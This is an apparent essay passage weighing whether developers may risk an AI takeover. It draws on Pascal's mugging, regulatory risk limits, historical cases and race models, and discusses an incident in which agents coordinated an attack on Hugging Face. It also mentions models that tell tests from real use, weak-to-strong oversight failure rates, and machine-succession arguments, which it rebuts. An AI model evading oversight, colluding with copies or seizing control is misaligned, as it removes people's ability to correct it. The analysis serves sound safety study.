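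Nordhaus's criticism of the infinite expected loss is correct for takeover. A takeover can't kill more people than there are, so the expected number of deaths among people now alive has a limit. But Weitzman's point about ignorance applies even more to takeover than to climate change, because climate scientists have evidence of temperatures from millions of years ago, while no one has ever observed a takeover. With so little evidence, only an unusually good argument could justify a probability very close to zero, and the outcomes that people consider least likely may still account for most of the expected loss.

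## How small must the risk be before it can be accepted?

If we weigh risks by multiplying each harm by its probability, a large enough harm can make up for any low probability. Anyone with a sufficiently terrible story can then demand obedience, however little reason there is to believe it. Critics suspect that people who argue against risking a takeover do the same thing by invoking the end of the world, admitting that it's unlikely, and insisting on precautions anyway. Answering these critics requires saying how low a probability must be before people may accept a risk or ignore it. Philosophers haven't agreed on a general rule, but regulators have set limits for particular dangers for decades.

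### A mugger who forgot his gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has left his gun at home. The mugger instead offers to come back the next day with ten times the contents of Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines because he thinks there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will do this. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal declines again because he doubts that the man has that much money. So far the probability has fallen faster than the reward has grown, so Pascal would still expect to lose money by accepting.

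The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The trick works because Pascal puts no upper limit on value and commits himself to a probability before he hears the final offer.

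*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces magic with human extinction. A stranger tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery of a certain ale is developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal's descendant can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must spend every waking moment working out which of their actions is least likely to end the human race.

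One reply is that equally wild stories point the other way, such as one about a second magician who rewards people for refusing to pay muggers. With no evidence for either magician, the two possibilities cancel out. This is a decent answer to the man in the alley, but it doesn't work for dangers that have evidence on one side. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AI systems could get out of control, and there is no comparable evidence that keeping them under control would cause a takeover.

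### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

The difficulty arises even without multiplying values by probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a very slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a chance of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of getting 10<sup>50,000</sup> years of life, and dies that night.

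Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. It can be timid, so that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

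Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts a version of the reckless view. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a guaranteed good if the outcome is valuable enough. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000, who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, it will bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the distant future. A fanatic pays for the research even if the chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

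Wilkinson's own intuition is against fanaticism, but he gives reasons not to trust it. People are bad at thinking about small probabilities. Many respondents considered a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that the alternatives are worse. If we avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how valuable the world can be, then how much good a donor can still do depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. A donor choosing between charities might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

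This is a real drawback, but fanaticism may not avoid it. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) shows that the principle behind the complaint, that remote and unaffected events should never change which option is better, conflicts with another principle that is very hard to give up. The second principle is that a gamble gets better if one of its possible outcomes improves and its probabilities stay the same. If everyone has to accept some strange dependence on distant events, then avoiding that dependence is a weaker reason to become a fanatic.

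People who want developers to avoid a takeover should not want fanaticism to be true anyway, since it can also justify taking the risk. A fanatic might build a superintelligence that had a 99.9% chance of killing everyone, because of the remaining chance that it would fill the galaxy with happy minds.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The obvious way to keep one's wallet is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. People have chosen very different thresholds. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which sensible people of that age don't worry about. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he is willing to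 treat 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as impossible. He thinks each person may choose a threshold, within reason.

The first problem is that any risk becomes negligible if you divide it into small enough pieces. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a takeover in the next 100 years. The average chance on any particular day is about 1 in 3.7 million. Someone who applies Buffon's threshold to each day separately can therefore ignore takeover, even though they would have to take it seriously over the whole century.

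Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ordering all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, so it doesn't matter how finely the outcomes are divided. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the proposal, including this one, either brings back verdicts much like the fanatic's or leads to circular preferences. Letting the threshold change with the context doesn't help. Thresholds also give great importance to trivial differences. A person might pay a fortune to raise a chance from just below the threshold to just above it, but nothing to double a chance that stays below.

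These are good objections to a rule meant to cover every conceivable gamble, but they don't oblige anyone to pay the mugger. A person can be confident that a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is too small to act on without knowing exactly where the line is, just as they can see that a man is bald without knowing exactly how few hairs count as bald.

### Does the objection apply to takeover?

Most of the estimates in dispute lie between about 0.1% and 10%. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest that any of these writers proposed, and 2 trillion times Monton's. The stakes are also limited if only people now alive are counted. If Pascal's mugger threatened to kill all 8.3 billion of them, with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of succeeding, the expected loss would be less than a millionth of a life, and he could not raise it by threatening more people. The objection is therefore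 much stronger against arguments that rely on 10<sup>16</sup> future lives than against a case for avoiding takeover that counts only the living.

A critic can reply that what matters when people choose is how much difference their choice makes, not the size of the total risk, and that this difference may be very small. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill once suggested, as a cautious guess, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. On those figures, somebody who gives $10,000 reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. That is still far above Monton's threshold, but most people would not find it very motivating.

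A leading developer is in a very different position from a donor. Suppose the total risk is 0.1% and one company accounts for a fifth of it, or 1 in 5,000. If the company withdrew and its rivals expanded enough to restore nine-tenths of the risk it had removed, the total risk would still fall by 1 in 50,000. If half of all takeovers would kill everyone, that reduction would save about 83,000 lives in expectation. Rivals who would build the technology anyway can therefore greatly reduce a developer's influence on the risk without making it negligible.

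Individual precautions inside the company do have tiny effects. If it could remove its 1 in 5,000 share of the risk only by getting 1,000 separate things right, each would reduce the risk by about 1 in 5 million. Engineers who ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would skip all of them, and the whole risk would remain. A threshold is sensible only if it is applied to such precautions together. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues that it is difficult to dismiss projects to protect the long-term future for their low odds without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

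The comparison with seat belts has a limit. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. That seems right. Fastening a seat belt takes two seconds, but a measure that would reduce the risk of takeover by one in a million could require a large sacrifice, and somebody who opposes it for that reason is not being careless.

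### What regulators accept

Regulators rarely discuss muggers, but they do have to decide when a dangerous machine is safe enough to use.

| Danger | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Each failure of the aircraft's systems that would be catastrophic |
| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Damage to the reactor core |
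| American nuclear reactors | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | A large, early release of radioactivity |
| Asteroids | 1% chance of impact | The point at which astronomers issue an international warning, for objects over about 10 metres wide |

Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration uses the first figure to define "extremely improbable", and European guidance explains where it came from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident in every million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures might destroy an aircraft, so they allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

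The nuclear figures are benchmarks that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to judge the risk from a plant. They are looser than many people would guess. The world has roughly 400 power reactors, so if each only just met the benchmark for core damage, one core would be damaged about every 25 years. But core damage does not necessarily harm the public. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside.

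Asteroids are different because nobody causes them and no regulator can forbid them. The 1% figure is a signal to act, and nobody has declared it an acceptable level of risk. In early 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%. That was enough to start international discussions, although the asteroid was only big enough to devastate a city. Governments also pay to look for much less likely impacts. Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century at about 1 in 150 million. NASA has continued to search anyway, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid as a test and succeeded in changing the asteroid's path.

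### Why these limits can't simply be copied

How strict a limit of one in a billion per hour is depends on how the hours are counted, and nothing in aviation settles how to count them for AI. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI agent all year. Together, they work 8.76 billion hours. If the chance of a takeover were one in a billion for each of those hours, the company should expect almost nine takeovers a year. If the company instead treated all the copies as one system that runs for 8,760 hours, the same limit would allow about a 1 in 114,000 chance of takeover a year.

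Extinction would also kill far more people than a plane crash. For it to add no more to expected deaths per hour than the loss of a 300-seat airliner, its probability limit would have to be about 28 million times lower. The airliner's limit is also based on the assumption that investigators will examine the wreckage and that other aircraft will be safer afterwards.

A third difference is that engineers arrive at such small numbers by multiplying probabilities, which works if the failures are independent. If each of two separate hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But a misaligned agent, unlike a faulty hydraulic system, might look for a way around the backup, and a million copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw. Once the copies can exchange messages, as the agents did before they attacked Hugging Face,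 they may exploit that flaw together.

A reactor benchmark has the advantage of applying to a whole installation for a whole year. But a reactor's worst accident contaminates a region, and an AI company's might spread further. It would make more sense to set one limit for the entire world and divide it among developers, as regulators divided the risk to an aircraft among its possible failures. With a world limit of one in a million a year and ten developers, each would get one in 10 million. An eleventh developer would reduce each share, so the other ten would have to become safer.

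### Could a bomb set fire to the sky?

Scientists had to consider a danger to everyone on Earth long before there were limits on how large such a risk could be. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to design the atomic bomb, wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, and work on the bomb continued.

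Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, after the United States had already exploded several bombs. They used pessimistic values for reactions that nobody had measured, and still found that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the complexity of their argument and its lack of a satisfactory experimental basis "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

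A famous threshold of about three in a million comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck published it in 1959 and reported that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that. According to Buck, the calculations gave a figure slightly below the threshold, but no known wartime document contains such a calculation. In his 1956 memoirs, Compton described a much stricter rule, that nobody should ever build the bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was simply impossible and not a matter of probability.

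Buck, who wasn't a physicist, may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have offered the number as an illustration. If Compton did mean it as a limit, it was a fairly generous one. About 2.4 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is about 7,000 expected deaths. That might have seemed acceptable to him during a war that was killing millions, but it is harder to justify for a commercial product.

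Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty depended on having made no mistake like the one in the predictions for the 1954 hydrogen bomb test. The argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was much stronger than those predictions, because it compared energy gained with energy lost under assumptions chosen to favor ignition. Nobody has a similar quantity to calculate for AI that would show a takeover to be impossible even under pessimistic assumptions.

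### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists responded with theory and with evidence from space. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying it. Three physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million.

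The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that, with 6 billion people alive, this bound established only that the expected number of deaths was no more than 120. Few people would approve a physics experiment that was going to kill 120 bystanders. Brookhaven's own reviewers relied mainly on their theoretical arguments, which gave much stronger grounds for confidence. Kent objected that people had presented the bound as sufficient by itself when it wasn't, and that nobody had decided beforehand how low it needed to be.

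CERN's reviewers did better when they assessed the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 such experiments. This argument had a gap, because a microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. So physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop the fast black holes.

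This is the best safety case anyone has made for a danger to the whole world, because similar events had already happened many times in nature without disaster. A developer of superintelligence has no comparable natural record to cite as evidence that releasing it would be safe.

### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists in the 1970s had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, and some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire the genes for a toxin or for cancer. They had no decisive calculation or natural experiment to settle the question. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do.

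The participants set no acceptable probability because they had no means of estimating one. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each group to a level of containment. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

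Asilomar shows that researchers can hold back before anyone has proved a danger, and without agreeing on a numerical limit on the risk. But the biologists had an easier problem than AI developers do. Their pause was short, the competitors were mostly academics who knew each other, and weakened bacteria let them study the danger with little chance of a disaster. Containment is harder to trust for an AI that is good at hacking. Some later critics also complain that the biologists discussed only laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things.

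### Limits proposed for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, his name for the probability that a very powerful AI will escape human control. He argued that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would be more willing to agree on international safety rules. The *Guardian*'s report gave Compton's limit as one in three million, nine times stricter than the correct figure of three in a million, and few people seem to have noticed the error.

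In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Tegmark and three of his students estimated how often weaker AI systems could successfully supervise a stronger one, using four games that included a debate and a contest over hiding flaws in computer code. They then worked out the best chain of supervisors, in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. When the strongest system's lead over the first supervisor was equivalent to a chess player scoring about ten points for each one an opponent scored, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate and no more than 14% of the time in the other games. These games are too simple to provide a real Compton constant, but they suggest that one plausible plan for controlling a superintelligence, used by itself, would carry a risk more than 100,000 times Compton's limit.

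Stuart Russell has suggested that the chance of extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. With 8.3 billion people alive, that amounts to 83 expected deaths a year. Over a century, the risk adds up to about one in a million, which is also Ord's estimate of the existential risk from asteroids and comets over the same period.

Charles Jones's economic models gave limits of 2% or more for a single gamble on AI, at least 2 million times higher than Russell's yearly figure. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Jones asks how much danger people would accept if they could get the benefits of AI in no other way, while safety limits usually apply where engineers could reduce the danger at a reasonable cost. Passengers' willingness to fly in a faulty aircraft rather than walk doesn't justify leaving the fault unrepaired. Russell's figure is still open to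 challenge, since many people would reasonably prefer a looser limit if making AI that safe would delay cures for common diseases by fifty years.

Present estimates exceed Russell's limit by so much that its exact value hardly matters for now. A 0.1% chance of extinction over the next century works out to about one in 100,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the limit. Paul Christiano's estimate of about 10% for a takeover within a year is 10 million times the limit, although not every takeover would end in extinction. Both estimates would still be too high if the limit were raised a hundredfold.

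### Can anyone show that a limit is met?

Testing alone can't show that a risk is this small. Being 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in *N* trials requires about 3*N* trials without a failure. That means 3 billion flight hours (about 340,000 years of continuous flying) for aviation's limit and 300 million years without an extinction for Russell's. Running many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the wait by much, because copies with the same hidden flaw don't provide independent evidence. And if a model can tell a test from real use, even a very long series of successful tests may show only how it behaves in tests.

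Aviation has the same difficulty with software. Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out, but a programming error is either there or it isn't, and regulators accept that nobody can usefully give a probability that one remains. Instead, they require developers to specify, check and test a program more thoroughly the more damage it could do. So regulators don't apply aviation's well-known numerical limit directly to software, the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI system.

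*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends that AI companies borrow several other methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. In the Delphi technique, experts give forecasts, see a summary of one another's reasons, and revise. A bow-tie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the safeguards along each path. These methods help a company find missing safeguards and record what it believes, but Koessler and Schuett say they are not enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. If the experts in a Delphi exercise start with estimates of 1% and 50%, discussion can't turn their opinions into a measurement.

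In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise. A risk threshold states how likely a given amount of harm may be. A capability threshold states what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards, which a company can test directly. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because current risk estimates are too unreliable. AI companies' own safety frameworks already mostly use capability thresholds. The weak point is translating risk thresholds into capability thresholds, since someone still has to judge that a model below a given capability threshold, or above it with certain safeguards, keeps the risk within the limit.

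For weak systems, that judgement is easy. A chess program can't take over the world, however badly its makers specified its goal, because it can only choose chess moves. The International AI Safety Report also based its verdict on current systems on what they can't do, an argument that doesn't require knowing a system's goals. But this argument stops working as systems become more capable. A developer of advanced AI would need to show that the system wouldn't try to take over, or that safeguards would stop it if it did. No developer has published an argument of either kind that would support a figure anywhere near three in a million, let alone one in 100 million.

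## Why should developers with good aims avoid a takeover?

Jacob Coxon trained AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A reporter who had interviewed him told PBS News Hour that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September 2026, after four months there, he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

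Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here". In the rest of his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He kept his job and didn't explain why in the post, though his colleague Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Dario Amodei, their chief executive, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

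Neither of these men is clearly the hero. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He was worried about the future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, but he still had shares in OpenAI. Hubinger was working on the problem that Coxon wanted somebody to solve.

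They agreed that the danger was real, so evidence about the danger can't settle which of them was right. What may people do if they believe that advanced AI could do enormous good and could also kill everyone? The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, objects to developers who state such a risk and keep building AI. To judge that objection, we need to know what is wrong with taking the risk and whether anything could excuse it.

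### Risking other people's lives

A mountaineer can accept a 1% chance of dying on Everest without wronging anyone, but a developer who accepts a 1% chance of a takeover imposes that risk on 8.3 billion people, hardly any of whom had a say. Joseph Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

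When asked, few people agree to the risk. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on this issue, and wording affects people's answers, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself.

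Still, consent can't be necessary for every risk. Anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. Airliners fly over the houses of people who never fly, and coal-fired power stations shorten the lives of people downwind. If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, almost nobody could do anything, so anyone who makes the consent argument has to explain why takeover is different.

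The legal scholar George Fletcher suggested in 1972 that reciprocity matters when one person puts another at risk. Drivers expose each other to roughly equal danger, so none of them takes unfair advantage of the rest. A pilot whose plane crashes into a farmhouse has exposed the farmer to a danger that the farmer never posed to the pilot. In a broader test, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

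Driving passes Hansson's test fairly well. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, insurers pay the injured, and a town that dislikes the danger can lower its speed limit. A nuclear power station is less fair, because it puts more risk on the nearest village than on the city that uses most of the electricity. But a regulator limits the risk, the owner has to pay for damage, and a government can close the plant.

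Advanced AI would probably benefit people outside the companies too, perhaps hugely, so it doesn't fail the test on that ground. But the gains and the power to decide are spread very unequally. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of a takeover as the shareholders but can expect to gain much less. After a takeover, no court could compensate the farmer, and the farmer would have nowhere to move. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the complaint about who decides even to Amodei's call for slower development, since his company is winning the race whose speed he proposes to regulate.

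American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why it should let them build AI, which Anthropic itself has compared to nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to work out how to govern such factories. This is a good reason not to ban AI altogether, but it doesn't justify making the weapons. Clark also concedes that someone other than the factory's owner should have a say in how it is run.

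Elected governments have had years to stop AI companies and have mostly let them continue. This is a partial defense of the companies, but the most important of those governments is the American one, and about 96% of the people at risk live in other countries.

A better defence appeals to what people *would* agree to if they understood the odds. Parents can accept a vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a child if the disease is much more likely to do so. Nobody knows which child will be unlucky, so the vaccine is a good bet for every child. If building advanced AI were a good bet for everyone alive, including the farmer in Malawi, the lack of actual consent would matter much less. But parents would refuse the vaccine if an equally good one existed without the side effect. Similarly, people who would accept some danger for the sake of cures could reasonably object to any part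 of that danger that developers could have removed. Fairness is therefore compatible with building advanced AI, but not with imposing a risk of takeover that careful developers could avoid, unless the people exposed have agreed to it through institutions that answer to them.

### A kind master

All this assumes that a takeover would be bad. Suppose instead that the machine is wise and kind. It ends war and disease, everyone is rich, and people spend their time as they like. Iain M. Banks described something close to this in his Culture novels. Vastly intelligent machines run a civilisation whose human citizens mostly have a wonderful time, and many readers would choose to live there.

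The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks developers with good aims would be making a mistake if they brought about a takeover. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power goes unused. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly every wish but could stop at any time. A superintelligence in control of the world would have that power over everyone. Its goodwill might make people comfortable, but they would have nothing else to rely on. Sparrow concludes that the arrival of a superintelligence would be a disaster even if researchers learned to make it friendly.

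The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised a difficulty for Pettit's theory in 2017. He argued that any large enough group of citizens could gang up on one person, so if the mere power to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Defenders can answer that the members of such a group would first have to find each other and agree, and that their victims could look for allies. A single superintelligence would need neither agreement nor allies, so its power over people would be much more like a master's than a crowd's.

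The stronger reply to Sparrow is that other things matter besides freedom from domination. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. A mother whose child is dying of it may not care much whether the cure comes from a servant or a ruler. Hundreds of millions of people already live under governments they can't remove, and rule by a kind machine would be much better for them. If rule by machines prevented a nuclear war, Sparrow would have to say that losing self-government is worse than the war, or admit that the outcome can matter more than who rules.

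That reply seems correct, though limited. Sparrow identifies a real loss but doesn't show that it would outweigh every gain. Accepting the machine's rule could be reasonable if somebody could guarantee its kindness forever and people had no other way to avoid catastrophe.

Today's developers have no reliable way to tell whether a system that has behaved well for years is kind or is waiting for a chance to act differently. Even a system that sincerely meant well could have mistaken values. Many well-meaning reformers in 1800 saw nothing wrong with denying women the vote. If they had built a machine to govern forever by the best values they knew, it would still be enforcing that rule today. People have corrected moral errors like this partly because no ruler has been permanent.

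A kind machine wise enough to run the world well could also help without taking over, by offering medicines and advice that people were free to refuse. Some of the benefit would be lost if people refused good advice, for example about a war. And a developer trying to build a benevolent ruler would be choosing a government for everyone else, so the problem of consent would return in a more extreme form.

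### Machines as heirs

Some people think humanity should give way to machines, whether or not the machines look after it. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this change without fearing it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the argument in four steps: nobody runs the world or speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Sutton sees the machines as humanity's offspring, and thinks it's up to people whether to be proud of them or horrified.

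Sutton sees the rise of designed minds as a great stage in the history of the universe, and someone who loves knowledge may well hope that it outlives our species. Neither view is misanthropic. The philosopher Derek Shiller made the moral case more directly in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. Others see resistance as prejudice. Max Tegmark recounts that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

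Much of the objection to takeover isn't speciesist. Most people would object just as strongly to being overthrown by humans who were cleverer and happier than they are. Someone can believe that machine minds matter as much as human ones and still deny that machines are entitled to push aside the people already here. Similarly, parents who hope their children will surpass them don't expect to lose their home to them.

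Sutton's four steps also don't support his conclusion about how to feel. Death is inevitable, but that isn't a reason to hasten it. Even if machines are bound to inherit the world eventually, a succession that people freely choose over many generations is very different from a seizure of power in the 2030s. Hilary Greaves had a gradual, chosen succession in mind when she allowed that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster. Sutton's first step also describes today's politics, which could change.

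Neither Sutton's hopes nor Shiller's argument is worth much if our machine successors turn out to have no experiences, as in Bostrom's example of a rich world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness. People who want worthy successors therefore have their own reason to avoid a takeover by whichever system escapes human control first, because they would get only one chance to choose.

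### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

So far, the case against risking a takeover has treated each developer as if it were alone. But others are developing AI too, and many people at AI companies think this completely changes the case. Carlsmith doesn't believe the benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk of building it. He thinks the only workable justification is that somebody else may build it otherwise. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would forfeit its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, though he adds that building it too fast is reckless.

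Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of race in *Racing to the precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's system avoids disaster is the winner's *s*. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing.

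Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. It will do that if winning at the lower safety level is worth more to it than letting the leader win:

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore risks losing if its safety level is above Δ/*e*. Suppose its lead (Δ) is 0.2. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

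More teams generally increase the danger because the leader is likely to be less far ahead. If capabilities are random and evenly distributed over some range, the leader is ahead by a third of that range on average when there are two teams, and by a sixth when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks.

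This is uncomfortable for a developer who joins the race to keep worse people from winning. Joining adds another team, and the developer's low opinion of its rivals is a form of enmity, which reduces safety. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

Even the best team can improve safety by withdrawing. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. The leader's margin is 0.1, so its safety level is 0.2. If either of the top two teams drops out, the other leads by at least 0.5, which is enough for it to be perfectly safe.

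But every team in this model cares equally about avoiding disaster, so the model excludes the reckless rival that people worry about. Such a rival wouldn't slow down just because its lead had grown. Carlsmith similarly points out that some companies and potential entrants seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one developer's restraint can't be expected to influence them.

A cruder calculation is more useful for that case. Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over, a careless rival's would have a 40% chance, and whoever builds first prevents the other from building. If the rival is certain to build one, the careful developer lowers the risk by building first. But if the rival has only a 60% chance of succeeding, holding back gives a 24% risk of takeover, compared with 30% from building. The race argument works here only if the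 rival is more than 75% likely to succeed. In general, that probability must be higher than the careful developer's risk divided by the rival's, so a developer that is only slightly safer needs to be nearly certain that its rival will succeed. The developer also has to estimate all three probabilities itself, and it stands to make a fortune if its estimates favor building.

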